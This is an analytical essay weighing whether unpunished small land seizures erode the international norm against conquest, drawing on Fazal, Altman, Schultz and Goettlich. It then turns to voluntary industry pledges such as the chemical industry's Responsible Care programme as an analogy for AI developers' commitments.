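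That essay appeared soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most of it concerns the threat to Ukraine's existence. In passing, Fazal suggested that accepting a limited violation might do more damage in the long run than rejecting a major one. Fazal's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) has a section on the idea. The original wording compares other states' reactions as well as the size of the violations. She thinks a small seizure is worse only because other states are likely to let it pass.

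### How a small seizure could do more harm

Fazal judges a norm's health by what other states say and do after a violation. She argues that an attempt to take over a whole country draws a strong response because it is unmistakable. A limited seizure draws a weaker one, especially in a place whose legal status is unclear, such as Taiwan or Western Sahara. States with territorial ambitions notice this and choose such places. Each weak response then makes the next seizure seem less likely to be punished and more normal, so the norm erodes slowly, but more surely than it would after one attempt to conquer a whole country.

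Fazal gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how her conclusion depends on the strength of the response to each kind of attack. Suppose an unpunished small seizure does 1 unit of damage to the norm and an unpunished total invasion does 10. Suppose also that a full response, severe enough to make the violator regret the attack, cancels all the damage, and a partial response cancels a proportional share. A small seizure that draws 20% of a full response then does 0.8 units of damage, while a total invasion that draws 95% does only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the small seizure is worse. But if the response to the invasion drops to 90%, the invasion does 1 unit of damage and is worse than the seizure.

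The result changes if small seizures are more common. If there are five for every invasion, their combined damage is 4 units, and the invasion does more harm only if the response to it is less than 60% of a full response. The argument is therefore much stronger for small seizures as a group than for any one of them. It also depends on the damage accumulating, because if the norm recovers between seizures, five may do little more harm than one.

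A territory's unclear legal status gives other governments an excuse to do nothing, as Fazal says, but it also makes their inaction weak evidence of how they would respond to an attack across a border that everyone recognises.

Two cases Fazal mentions suggest that the victim's strength and its allies' interests affect how strongly others respond at least as much as the amount of land taken. Argentina took very little land when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, yet British forces soon expelled it. North Vietnam took over all of South Vietnam in 1975 and kept it.

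### Crimea, Donbas and Nagorno-Karabakh

Her main evidence is the contrast between 2014 and 2022. When Russia annexed Crimea, many governments condemned it and several imposed sanctions, but they did little else, and Russia kept the peninsula. In 2022 Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions and armed Ukraine. Opposition also grew in the UN General Assembly. In 2014, 100 states supported a resolution rejecting the change in Crimea's status, 11 opposed it and 58 abstained. In October 2022, after Russia had claimed four more Ukrainian regions, 143 states voted to condemn the attempted annexation, 5 voted against and 35 abstained. Support rose from 59% to 78% of the states that took part.

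Both resolutions concerned the annexation of part of Ukraine, so the amount of land Russia claimed cannot fully explain the difference. By October 2022 governments had also watched more than seven months of full-scale war. The difference fits Fazal's view that an open attack on a whole state provokes a stronger reaction. It fits less well with her view that the response to Crimea had made limited conquest normal, because then we would expect more governments to have tolerated the later annexations.

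The stronger reaction did not last everywhere. Fazal observed that by March 2025 the outrage had become more muted, many countries had kept normal relations with Russia, and the US commitment to sanctions was in doubt. This supports her worry about the norm but weakens her contrast between large and small seizures. If the response to a total invasion also fades, the invasion may damage the norm more than a small seizure would.

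Fazal considers what would have happened if Russia had attacked only Donbas in 2022, meaning the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. She thinks the territorial result might have been similar, with Russia holding Donbas and a smaller Ukraine surviving, but that other states would have responded less vigorously. In her view, the norm against conquest would then have been on "a more certain, if slower, path of erosion".

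This is plausible, but nobody can check it. Future aggressors comparing two wars with a similar territorial result would also presumably look at how much the attacker lost, not only at how much land it gained. In a *Joint Statement* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the leaders of Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine reported in November that Russia had suffered record losses for minimal gains that year. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are even roughly right, the full-scale war has given future aggressors more reason for caution than a quick seizure of Donbas would have, and much of that is due to Ukraine's own army.

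Fazal's example of a small seizure that the world barely noticed is Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. It is a poor test of the norm because the region was part of Azerbaijan when Azerbaijan became independent from the Soviet Union. Armenian forces held it, along with surrounding land, after a ceasefire in 1994. Azerbaijan recovered some of the territory in a 2020 war and the rest in 2023.

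Azerbaijan did not take territory from another state in the sense that the norm forbids, although lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force to recover land it lost to occupation. The takeover also had terrible consequences for the people who lived there. Other governments may have responded weakly because they already regarded the land as Azerbaijan's. If so, their weak response is consistent with a healthy norm. The earlier Armenian occupation is a better example of impunity, since it lasted more than 25 years and ended when Azerbaijan became strong enough to reverse it.

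### Why excuses are a good sign

Fazal thinks the norm survives, mainly because violators still make excuses. Putin argued that Ukraine was not a real state, which would put it outside the norm's protection. China describes Taiwan as part of its own territory. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, has used the M23 rebel group as a front for incursions into the Democratic Republic of the Congo while insisting that Rwanda is not involved. When Venezuela held a referendum in 2023 on taking land from Guyana, it appealed to old international agreements and ignored recent court rulings against it. A government would have no reason to go to this trouble if it thought others no longer cared about conquest. Fazal concludes that the norm will have died when states stop invoking it or rationalising their violations.

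These are mostly disputes about whether the rule applies to a particular case, and norms tend to survive such disputes. But an excuse can do a lot of damage if other governments accept it. In 2023 China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said that former Soviet countries lacked an effective status in international law. If that view became common, more than a dozen countries could lose the protection of the ban on conquest, even if every textbook still included the ban. European officials condemned the remark and Beijing distanced itself from it. These reactions are better evidence for the norm than the excuse itself, which shows only that a violator expects others to listen to it.

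By the same test, a leader who offers no excuse is a bad sign. Fazal thinks President Trump's proposals to buy Greenland and make Canada the 51st US state seem to favour deals over coercion, but his refusal to rule out force worries her. Benjamin Netanyahu went further in 2019, when, as Israel's prime minister, he argued that a state that starts a war of aggression and loses territory cannot claim it back. He was defending a general exception for land taken in self-defence, which the 1970 Declaration does not allow.

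### When other states recognise a seizure

Netanyahu was speaking about the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. The United States recognised Israeli sovereignty there in March 2019, and in December 2020 it recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. Morocco has occupied Western Sahara since the 1970s, and the people of the territory have never had the vote on their future that international bodies called for. Between 2019 and 2021, more than two dozen Arab and African states opened consulates there, implying acceptance of Moroccan rule.

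These cases and Crimea are central to a similar argument by the legal scholars Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi. In *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, a Columbia Law School interview about their joint research, Hakimi argues that the ban on annexation became so well established that people stopped noticing it. Lawyers and diplomats came to treat it as part of other rules, above all the ban on aggression, so too few governments now defend it as a rule in its own right. She also thinks the norm has depended heavily on American power, and that many states have become less willing to side with Ukraine because they treat Russia's invasion as part of a contest over American dominance.

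This differs from Fazal's argument because it has little to do with the size of a seizure. The norm's most powerful defender accepted claims to the Golan Heights and Western Sahara that it had previously refused to accept, though neither territory was newly seized in 2019. That is a more direct sign of decay than a failure to impose sanctions. A government that does nothing may simply think that action would be too burdensome, whereas one that recognises the claim is giving up the rule in that case. A seizure can therefore weaken the norm decades after it happens.

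Part of their evidence is less convincing. Hakimi cites several territorial conflicts that have recently escalated, including those between Israel and Hamas, Venezuela and Guyana, and Ethiopia and Somalia. The last grew out of Ethiopia's agreement with Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia, to gain access to the sea, and involved no conquest. More territorial disputes may mean that the ban is under pressure, but they do not show that states are breaking it more often.

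### What Russia may keep

Recognition is now the main question in Ukraine. Fazal thinks any transfer of Ukrainian land to Russia would make conquest more normal, but that the harm would depend on the form of the transfer. A frozen conflict, in which Russia controls land that most of the world still regards as Ukrainian, would do less harm. Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which Russia controls but most states consider part of Georgia, already have this status. An internationally recognized transfer would do more harm, especially if the United States approved it.

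The United States has since offered to recognise Russian control of Ukrainian territory, some of it de jure (as a matter of law) and some only de facto (as a fact). In April 2025 it proposed de jure recognition of Russian control of Crimea and de facto recognition of Russia's occupation of land in four other regions, according to Axios' *Trump's "final offer" for peace requires Ukraine to accept Russian occupation* (2025). A plan from that November, which The Star published as *Draft of U.S.-backed peace proposal for Ukraine* (2025), offered de facto recognition of Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian. DW reported that the offer included areas Russian forces had failed to capture.

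The American proposals of autumn 2026 relied more on ambiguity. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes an October plan that combined the zone with eased sanctions on Russia. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026) reports that in November American negotiators suggested moving the borders of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Putin could then claim all of Donbas on paper, while Ukraine kept the cities it held.

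Ukraine rejected the idea. A source close to its negotiators said it would never recognise Russia's control of occupied land, either de facto or de jure, as Meduza reported in *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). Putin also ruled out any compromise over Donbas in October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin refuses to compromise on Donbas in talks with Nordic leaders* (2026). The talks have stalled over about 5,200 square kilometres that Russia demands but has not captured, a figure from The Moscow Times' Russian-language report on Ukraine's refusal (2026).

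By early December 2026 there was no settlement, so none of the American offers of recognition had taken effect. On 4 December, Ukraine and its European partners called on Russia to agree a date for talks (*E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Russia had not accepted their proposed format (*Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, Nowakowsky, 2026). Under that proposal, European governments would lift sanctions gradually if Russia complied with a peace agreement, and the EU could restore them at once if Russia did not. The United States had already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy.

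In 2022 Fazal wanted the Western allies to keep at least some sanctions until Putin recognised Ukraine's pre-2014 borders. The EU now wants an agreement on territory before it eases sanctions, but that agreement need not restore those borders. European leaders still defend the norm, insisting that nobody may change borders by force. The American offers are a more serious sign of decay, but they are a response to the largest violation since 1990, so they do little to support the claim that small seizures are the greater danger.

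### Did 2014 lead to 2022?

Fazal wrote in 2022 that the weak response to Crimea had probably emboldened Putin. In 2025 she wrote more cautiously that the response "may have paved the way" for the full-scale invasion. The order of events fits, since Putin took a limited piece of land, kept it despite sanctions, and attacked all of Ukraine eight years later.

But Crimea could have led to the invasion without any change in the norm. Russia used the peninsula as a base for the wider war, so the first seizure made the next one militarily easier. The two attacks may also have had a common cause. Putin was already saying in 2008, six years before Russia seized Crimea, that Ukraine was "not even a state". The weak response to Crimea was therefore not the source of his ambition, but Fazal's explanation could still be right, since a leader can want something for years and act only when the consequences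 look tolerable.

The size of the second attack also fits her argument poorly. If Putin had learned from Crimea that the world tolerates small seizures, his obvious next move was another one, such as the attack on Donbas alone that Fazal imagines. Instead he launched the kind of attack most likely to provoke a strong response. He may have inferred from the weak reaction to Crimea that the West would not resist a much larger attack, which is consistent with the learning mechanism. Or he may have paid little attention to foreign reactions because he expected a quick victory. Fazal notes that he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight.

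Records of what Putin and his advisers expected from the West in early 2022 would help decide between these explanations, but they would show only how one government treated one neighbour. Testing the claim that unpunished seizures encourage other states requires many more cases. Fazal's essays rely on a handful of prominent examples, whereas Altman and Schultz have collected data on seizures across many decades.

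## What does the record of land seizures since 1945 show?

Much of the confidence in the norm against conquest comes from counts of wars. Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) counted territorial conflicts between states since 1648 and how many ended with land changing hands. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) reprints the totals. The last two columns here come from dividing those totals.

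| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts in which land changed hands | Share | Changes of hands per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

In the three centuries before 1945, at least three quarters of territorial conflicts moved a border, compared with fewer than a third afterward. Zacher concluded that states had become much less inclined to revise borders by force, and many scholars attributed the change to the norm against conquest.

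The last column shows that land changed hands less often after 1945 than between the world wars, but about as often as in the three earlier periods. States also fought over land more often than in any earlier period, at 7.3 conflicts a decade compared with 2.4 between 1815 and 1917. This is partly because there were far more states, and so more borders to fight over. The UN grew from 51 members in 1945 to 189 in 2000. In 2025, Kenneth Schultz adjusted for this by dividing the number of forcible transfers since 1816 by the number of neighbouring pairs of states. This adjustment makes the decline after the Second World War clearer.

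Counting wars also misses small seizures that happen without a war, as when a navy takes an empty reef by landing a few marines. This matters because Fazal's argument is largely about seizures that provoke little reaction.

### Counting the small seizures

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, counts attempts at conquest instead. An attempt can target a whole state or a small part of one, and it counts even if it fails or does not lead to war. A list of successful conquests would leave out the Falklands, for example, although Argentina's rulers plainly thought they could keep the islands. Altman also looks at how many people lived in the target area and whether soldiers were defending it.

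Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts to seize territory between 1918 and 2024, an average of about 1.6 a year (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026).

Earlier studies had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost ceased after 1975. Altman found that this was roughly true of attempts to conquer whole states, but that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars had realised. Before 1945, a government that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, governments have more often seized a small area first and then tried to avoid a war, a strategy known as the fait accompli. They increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the other side was less likely to fight. These seizures were still gambles, and the Dickey Center's summary of the book attributes many of the wars since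 1945 to gambles of this kind that went wrong.

The number of land seizures since 1945 depends heavily on whether almost empty places are counted. When The Economist removed small islands and unpopulated areas from Altman's data in 2022, the count of violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none. Using a different dataset, it estimated that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940 perhaps 1% of the world's population came under new rulers through conquest. In the forty years to 2022, leaving out Ukraine, fewer than 100,000 people did, or about 0.001%. Almost all of them lived in areas that changed hands in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which most governments already regarded as Azerbaijan's. Ukraine is a large omission, since Crimea alone had about two million inhabitants, but the fall is steep enough that adding Crimea would not reverse it.

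So there are two trends since 1945. Seizures of populated territory became very rare, while seizures of small, lightly defended places carried on.

### A constraint on taking land or on starting wars?

Altman's conclusion is awkward for both sides of the argument about erosion. He argues that if states had absorbed a rule against taking land, they should have given up small seizures along with large ones, but they gave up only the kind likely to start a war. He infers that governments are constrained from aggression that risks war, not from taking land itself. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, and the new data undermine most of the evidence that the norm suppressed either one.

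O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also doubts that a territorial integrity norm can adequately explain the pattern. He points out that conquests, peace treaties, declarations of war and changes to state boundaries have declined or disappeared together. The wars that remain are increasingly faits accomplis, and other states often refuse to recognise the results as legal. A rule about territory alone would not obviously lead governments to stop declaring war.

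A good reply to Altman is that the risk of war depends partly on the norm. Iraq faced a huge coalition after it annexed Kuwait, and several of the governments that joined had no quarrel of their own with Iraq. If other states are more willing to fight over a large seizure because they think conquest is wrong, then an aggressor who avoids large seizures out of fear is responding indirectly to the norm. Hensel, Allison and Khanani's *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (2009) offers some support for this. They used treaties since the nineteenth century to measure the norm's strength and found that its strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted it, while signing a treaty had less effect in itself.

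Their study also found that general guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, but treaties that banned only violent gains were associated with more. This may be because states that already have dangerous neighbours are keener to get such a promise. It seems unlikely that the promise itself makes a government want to seize land.

The choice of targets doesn't settle the matter either. Schultz observes that later conquests more often involve grey areas, where ownership was contested or had never been determined. A government that cares about the norm would prefer such places because it can deny taking anyone else's land, but so would one that cares only about avoiding war, since the victim's allies are less likely to fight for a doubtful claim. A better test would be empty, undefended land whose ownership nobody disputes. If only the fear of war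 mattered, governments should be tempted to seize such land when its owner is too weak or too indifferent to fight for it.

On either reading, small seizures look less dangerous than Fazal thinks. A state that seizes an empty island because nobody will fight over it learns very little about what would happen if it attacked a city. If governments stopped making large seizures because they feared war, small ones could weaken that fear only if potential aggressors misread them.

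The motives behind small seizures make that kind of learning even less likely. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, concluded that the economic or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain why states risk war over very small areas. States more often seize territory to be seen seizing it. The push often comes from military officers who want promotion or political office, especially where the armed forces have a lot of political power. These officers can get publicity by taking one hill, and have much less reason to go on and take a province. They also respond mainly to rivals and superiors at home, so they may give little weight to what happened to another country's officers after a seizure on another continent, though they would presumably notice if those officers had all been dismissed.

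### Eight decades without a slide

If small seizures erode the norm against large ones, eighty years of them should have led states to target places with more people and more soldiers, and to try more often to conquer whole states. For most of that period there was no such shift, which is consistent with the view that small seizures fall within a tolerated margin.

Large conquests are so rare that even a big change in their frequency would be hard to see, which makes their scarcity weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that attempts on whole states used to occur at random, on average once every 30 years. The expected number in the 34 years from 1991 to 2024 would then be λ = 34/30, or about 1.13, and the probability of exactly one attempt would be λe<sup>−λ</sup>, or 36%. If decay of the norm had doubled the rate, that probability would still be 23%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022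 was the one clear attempt in those years, so the record favours the old rate over the doubled one by only about three to two. Neither the invasion nor the three quiet decades before it is enough to show whether the norm has eroded or remained stable.

The small seizures are better evidence because there are many more of them, and their trend counts against erosion. Altman found that challengers moved towards emptier and less defended places, as if they still expected a fight over more important ones. If decades of impunity had been raising the threshold for a response, challengers should have grown bolder and begun to take places with towns and garrisons.

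A defender of Fazal has three answers. The first is that erosion is slow, as Fazal herself expects. This is a fair point, but even a slow process should move in the predicted direction. An effect that is not visible in the choice of targets for decades, and then appears all at once, needs further explanation.

The United States could be that explanation. It had largely satisfied its own territorial ambitions by the early twentieth century, and afterwards it did more than any other state to protect borders elsewhere. States might have been losing belief in the rule all along, while fear of the United States kept large conquests rare. The damage would appear only when American support for the rule weakened, as it has since 2025. This is the most serious of the three answers, because it explains why the record could show so little erosion for so long.

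But American enforcement was never consistent. The United States tolerated Israel's seizures in 1967 and Turkey's in Cyprus in 1974, both much larger than an islet, and no general rush to seize land followed. Some regions also upheld borders without an American guarantee. Latin American states had resolved most of their territorial conflicts by the 1930s, and Schultz notes that none of their settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War. African governments agreed to keep their colonial borders soon after independence because they feared that any attempt to redraw them would encourage separatists everywhere, including at home. If the American explanation is right, seizures should now increase mainly in places that relied on American protection, but less than two years of weaker American support is too short a time to tell.

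The remaining evidence for the erosion hypothesis is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which fits well enough as a case of one aggressor returning to the same victim. But it is weak evidence about the rest of the world. Fazal calls the invasion an outlier because it was an attempt to capture an entire sovereign country, and one outlier cannot show that other governments have become more willing to try the same thing.

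### How a seizure in one place could unsettle another

Schultz distinguishes three ways a successful conquest might threaten borders elsewhere. A small seizure could do much more damage in some of these ways than in others.

In the *power* channel, conquered land can bring resources or a better military position, which make the next conquest easier. Schultz cites Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, who found that in Europe between 1490 and 1790, states that had grown through war tended to grow further. Other countries may also join the conqueror, as Hungary and Italy joined Germany in the Second World War partly to satisfy their own territorial ambitions. Rivals may seize land to limit the conqueror's gains, as the Soviet Union did when it occupied the Baltic states in 1940.

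This channel depends on the aggressor wanting more. A government with one limited aim may stop once it has achieved it. Large conquests are also more dangerous than small ones through this channel, since an uninhabited rock adds almost nothing to a state's power. Small places of great military value, such as Crimea, are exceptions.

The *credibility* channel works through beliefs about whether powerful states will defend weak ones. It is close to the learning mechanism, and there is some evidence for it. David Carter and Scott Abramson found that governments make more territorial claims when the leading powers are weak or distracted. Schultz doubts that a loss of credibility in one region has much effect in others. If the United States abandoned Ukraine, European governments would have reason to doubt its promises to them. But Venezuela, which claims two-thirds of Guyana, could not safely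 conclude that Washington would abandon Guyana too. If American forces moved from Europe to East Asia, China might face a stronger deterrent than before.

Finally, the *normative* channel works through what governments and their citizens consider acceptable. Serious violations set precedents and make a joint response harder to organise. Schultz takes this danger seriously, especially now that the United States has less standing to object, but he accepts that violations sometimes strengthen norms.

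A small seizure in one region could plausibly contribute to a larger one elsewhere only through the credibility and normative channels. Both require people in the second region to see the cases as alike, but a reef in the South China Sea and a province in eastern Europe have little in common beyond the rule that protects them.

### Old borders are quiet borders

All three channels matter less if few governments want their neighbours' land. Schultz thinks few governments are eager to expand and restrained only by the norm, though people who fear a return of conquest often assume that many are. He found that the chance of a new territorial dispute between neighbours falls steeply with the age of the pair, the time they have gone without a dispute, and the years since their last one ended. After two decades of peace, new disputes are extremely rare.

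He explains this by the effects of a settled border. People on each side know whose laws apply, which police will come and where to pay taxes. Investors and traders are more willing to do business across a border that is unlikely to move, and that business gives both governments something to lose. Populations also shift, sometimes through migration or ethnic cleansing, so that fewer people live on what they consider the wrong side.

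Old borders may be quiet partly because the borders most prone to disputes have already dropped out of the undisputed group. Suppose half of all borders are calm, with a 0.1% chance of a new dispute each year, and half are tense, with a 10% chance. The average chance starts at about 5%. After twenty years, 98% of the calm borders but only 12% of the tense ones remain undisputed. The average chance among those remaining borders has fallen to 1.2%, although no individual border has become safer.

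Long-settled borders are safer under either explanation, so it doesn't much matter which one is right when predicting where trouble will start. It matters more for the erosion hypothesis. If settling a border makes it safer, settled borders should withstand some weakening of the norm. If those borders were peaceful all along, their past peace is little evidence of how they would hold up if the norm weakened.

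Schultz estimates that in 2025, 80% of pairs of neighbouring states had either never had a territorial dispute or had resolved their last one at least twenty years earlier. Another 6% had resolved one within the past twenty years. In 7% of pairs, a claim remained open but neither side had used or threatened force over it in that time. The remaining 7%, or 24 pairs, had active disputes in which force had been used or threatened during those two decades.

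This concentration is what we would expect if there were a tolerated margin. If conquest were spreading by imitation, new disputes should appear along previously quiet borders, but most active disputes are decades old. Schultz therefore treats the reopening of settled borders as the most destabilising outcome, and also the least likely. If the norm were eroding, the first signs would probably appear between pairs of states with dormant claims.

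But a desire for territory can persist through a quiet period. Russia's border with independent Ukraine was a little over twenty years old when Russia took Crimea. Many Russians still regarded the peninsula as theirs and wanted it back, but Russia did not act on that wish until it had an opportunity.

### A rule that changes shape

Goettlich rejects the assumption, shared by both hypotheses, that the rule stays the same and either erodes or holds. He argues that limits on conquest are much older than 1945 and that whom they protect has changed repeatedly. Between 1815 and 1914, European states took no territory from one another's formally established colonies. None of the 18 wars between European powers in that period were about colonial competition, compared with 4 of 29 in the previous century. The same governments were conquering African and Asian peoples with great brutality, so Goettlich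 calls the arrangement an "etiquette of thieves".

One of his cases is a small seizure from 1885, when Russian troops attacked an Afghan force near Panjdeh, on a frontier that had not been clearly marked. Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations and had promised to defend it, and the two empires came close to war. Local officers probably launched the attack without orders. A joint boundary commission kept working through the crisis, and Russia kept Panjdeh by giving up other land that had not been in dispute, rather than claiming it by right of conquest. The new boundary then ended a long series of Russian advances through Central Asia.

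The Panjdeh crisis led to a firmer line, perhaps because Russia had to give something up in return for what it took and because both sides now knew exactly which step would mean war. Someone who believes that small breaches lead to larger ones would have expected Russia's success to invite another advance. Power mattered as well as etiquette. When a French expedition met a larger Anglo-Egyptian force at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the officers were very polite to one another, but France withdrew largely because it was unprepared to fight Britain.

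The etiquette did not protect states outside it, such as the Ottoman Empire. The great powers formally committed themselves to the empire's territorial integrity in 1856, but European states kept taking its land because they did not regard it as a fully "civilised" member of their group. A count of only the seizures between European colonies would miss these breaches and show perfect compliance for a century.

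Goettlich expects something similar now. He thinks the absolute ban on annexation may well weaken, and that the clearest sign would be widespread recognition of Russia's conquests in eastern Ukraine. But he doubts that conquest would then become lawful everywhere. Territorial integrity might become one principle that governments weigh against others, such as self-determination. Russia could then appeal to the wishes of Russian-speakers in a neighbouring country, but would struggle to justify an invasion of Mongolia, where few Russians live. Almost every state, including Russia and Iran, still endorses territorial integrity in general terms. The only major exception he finds is the United States under Donald Trump.

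This is reassuring for Mongolia but much less so for a country with a large Russian minority. It also exposes a weakness in the tolerated-margin hypothesis, which predicts that the core of the rule will hold. If governments gradually redefine that core to exclude certain kinds of countries, those countries could lose their protection while the number of seizures might hardly change. Counts of seizures therefore need to be paired with a record of which excuses other governments accept.

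### What citizens think of conquest

Survey experiments can test part of the normative channel directly. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information, so any difference in their answers must come from the information or from chance.

For *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (2024), Deniz Aksoy, Ted Enamorado and Tony Zirui Yang surveyed people in China and prompted some of them to think about the invasion before asking about Taiwan. Those respondents were more likely to think that using force against Taiwan would be morally justified. This is some of the most direct evidence that a violation in one place can make people more accepting of force elsewhere, even when their country had no part in the original dispute.

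This result doesn't test the claim about small seizures, because the invasion was the largest violation in decades. If anything, it suggests that a large breach can damage the norm even when it meets strong resistance, the opposite of what Fazal's contrast implies. Reminding people of the war may also change what they tell an interviewer only briefly.

The evidence from Israel is more encouraging for the norm. After the Assad regime collapsed in December 2024, Israel seized territory in Syria. Cavari, Efrat and Yair found in *Contemplating Conquest* that Israelis were more supportive of holding the land under military control alone than of settling civilians there or annexing it. International law rules out civilian settlement as well as annexation, and the respondents seem to have been sensitive to roughly that distinction even though their own country stood to gain.

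Cavari and colleagues see this as a good sign for the power of norms, even though they believe the norm against conquest is eroding. But it may also be a bad sign, because a public that objects to annexation and accepts occupation gives its government a reason to occupy land indefinitely without claiming it. A government could use the experiment to judge how far it can go before the public begins to object. Some respondents may also have been thinking about the burdens of annexation, such as diplomatic isolation or the need to govern more Syrians, and not about the law.

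Public attitudes affect conquest only through leaders, who have their own reasons for starting or avoiding wars. If Altman and Lee are right about ambitious officers, opinions inside the army may matter most.

### What the counts cannot separate

The stricter test of the erosion hypothesis is to compare what follows punished and unpunished seizures. This is difficult because other states are more likely to punish weak aggressors, which are also less able to try again.

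Suppose that 100 strong states and 100 weak ones each seize some land. Eighty of the strong states and 20 of the weak ones go unpunished. Half of the strong states and a tenth of the weak ones will seize land again whether or not they are punished. So 42 of the 100 unpunished states reoffend (40 strong and 2 weak), compared with 18 of the 100 punished states (10 strong and 8 weak). Impunity appears to more than double the risk of another seizure, even though punishment has no effect in this example.

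The opposite bias is also possible. If governments punish only the aggressors they consider most dangerous, punished states may reoffend more often than unpunished ones even though punishment works. A comparison would have to account for each aggressor's strength and how much it wanted the land, and the second is very hard to observe.

The wider decline of conquest presents the same problem on a larger scale, because the UN Charter, nuclear weapons, American predominance and a more open world economy arrived within a few years of one another. Schultz divides the explanations into two groups that have different implications for the future, though both fit the data up to 2024. If conquest declined because land matters less to modern economies and war has become more destructive, the decline should survive a weaker norm. If it depended on the norm, American leadership, open trade and democracy,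 there is more reason to worry, since all of these are now under strain.

A list of attempted seizures also omits those that governments considered and rejected, so it cannot show how many the norm deterred, or how that number has changed over the past thirty years. Archives sometimes reveal such cases, but usually only decades later.

A more promising test would use the finding that territorial claims increase when the leading powers are distracted. Some seizures go unpunished because they happen during an unrelated crisis, not because the aggressor is strong or its claim is good. If those seizures led to more and larger ones, by the same state or by others watching, that would be much stronger evidence than the totals can provide that small breaches erode the norm against larger ones.

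## What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries?

Companies have for decades made public promises that carry no penalty if broken, and checking whether they kept them is often easier than measuring restraint among states. For example, American chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers can compare companies that made a promise with similar ones that did not. AI developers also resemble chemical firms and banks more than governments, because they compete for customers, answer to investors, and can usually leave a voluntary scheme whenever they want.

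A pledge can fail without eroding. It may be *weak from the start*, with signatories never behaving much differently from other companies. It may *decay*, as members keep it less well over the years or gradually loosen its terms. Members may also *abandon* it over a few months. If small breaches lead to larger ones, we should expect decay. A pledge that was always weak had little influence to erode, and a sudden collapse may be unrelated to earlier breaches, although years of decay could make it easier for members to leave.

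### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage the reputation of them all. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

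The Chemical Manufacturers Association's Responsible Care program had six codes, which listed more than a hundred management practices but did not say how much pollution a company could emit. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to make progress.

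King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. However, this stricter test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

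Compared with the years before the programme, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions was about 10.8 percentage points higher after 1990. Members' rate was only about 1.7 points higher. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most among companies that hadn't joined, by drawing critics' attention to them.

This looks like a pledge that was weak from the start. But King and Lenox averaged the years from 1990 to 1996, so their result could hide a brief improvement. Their membership data are better evidence against decay. If companies behaved well only while others did, the lack of penalties should have attracted polluters that wanted to look responsible and driven cleaner firms away. King and Lenox found no sign of either.

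Later research found worse results for pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline.

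The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented. Companies perhaps took the safety codes more seriously because an accident damages their own equipment and injures their own staff, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

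### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The system began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, expected emissions to fall because companies could no longer assess their own compliance.

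In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

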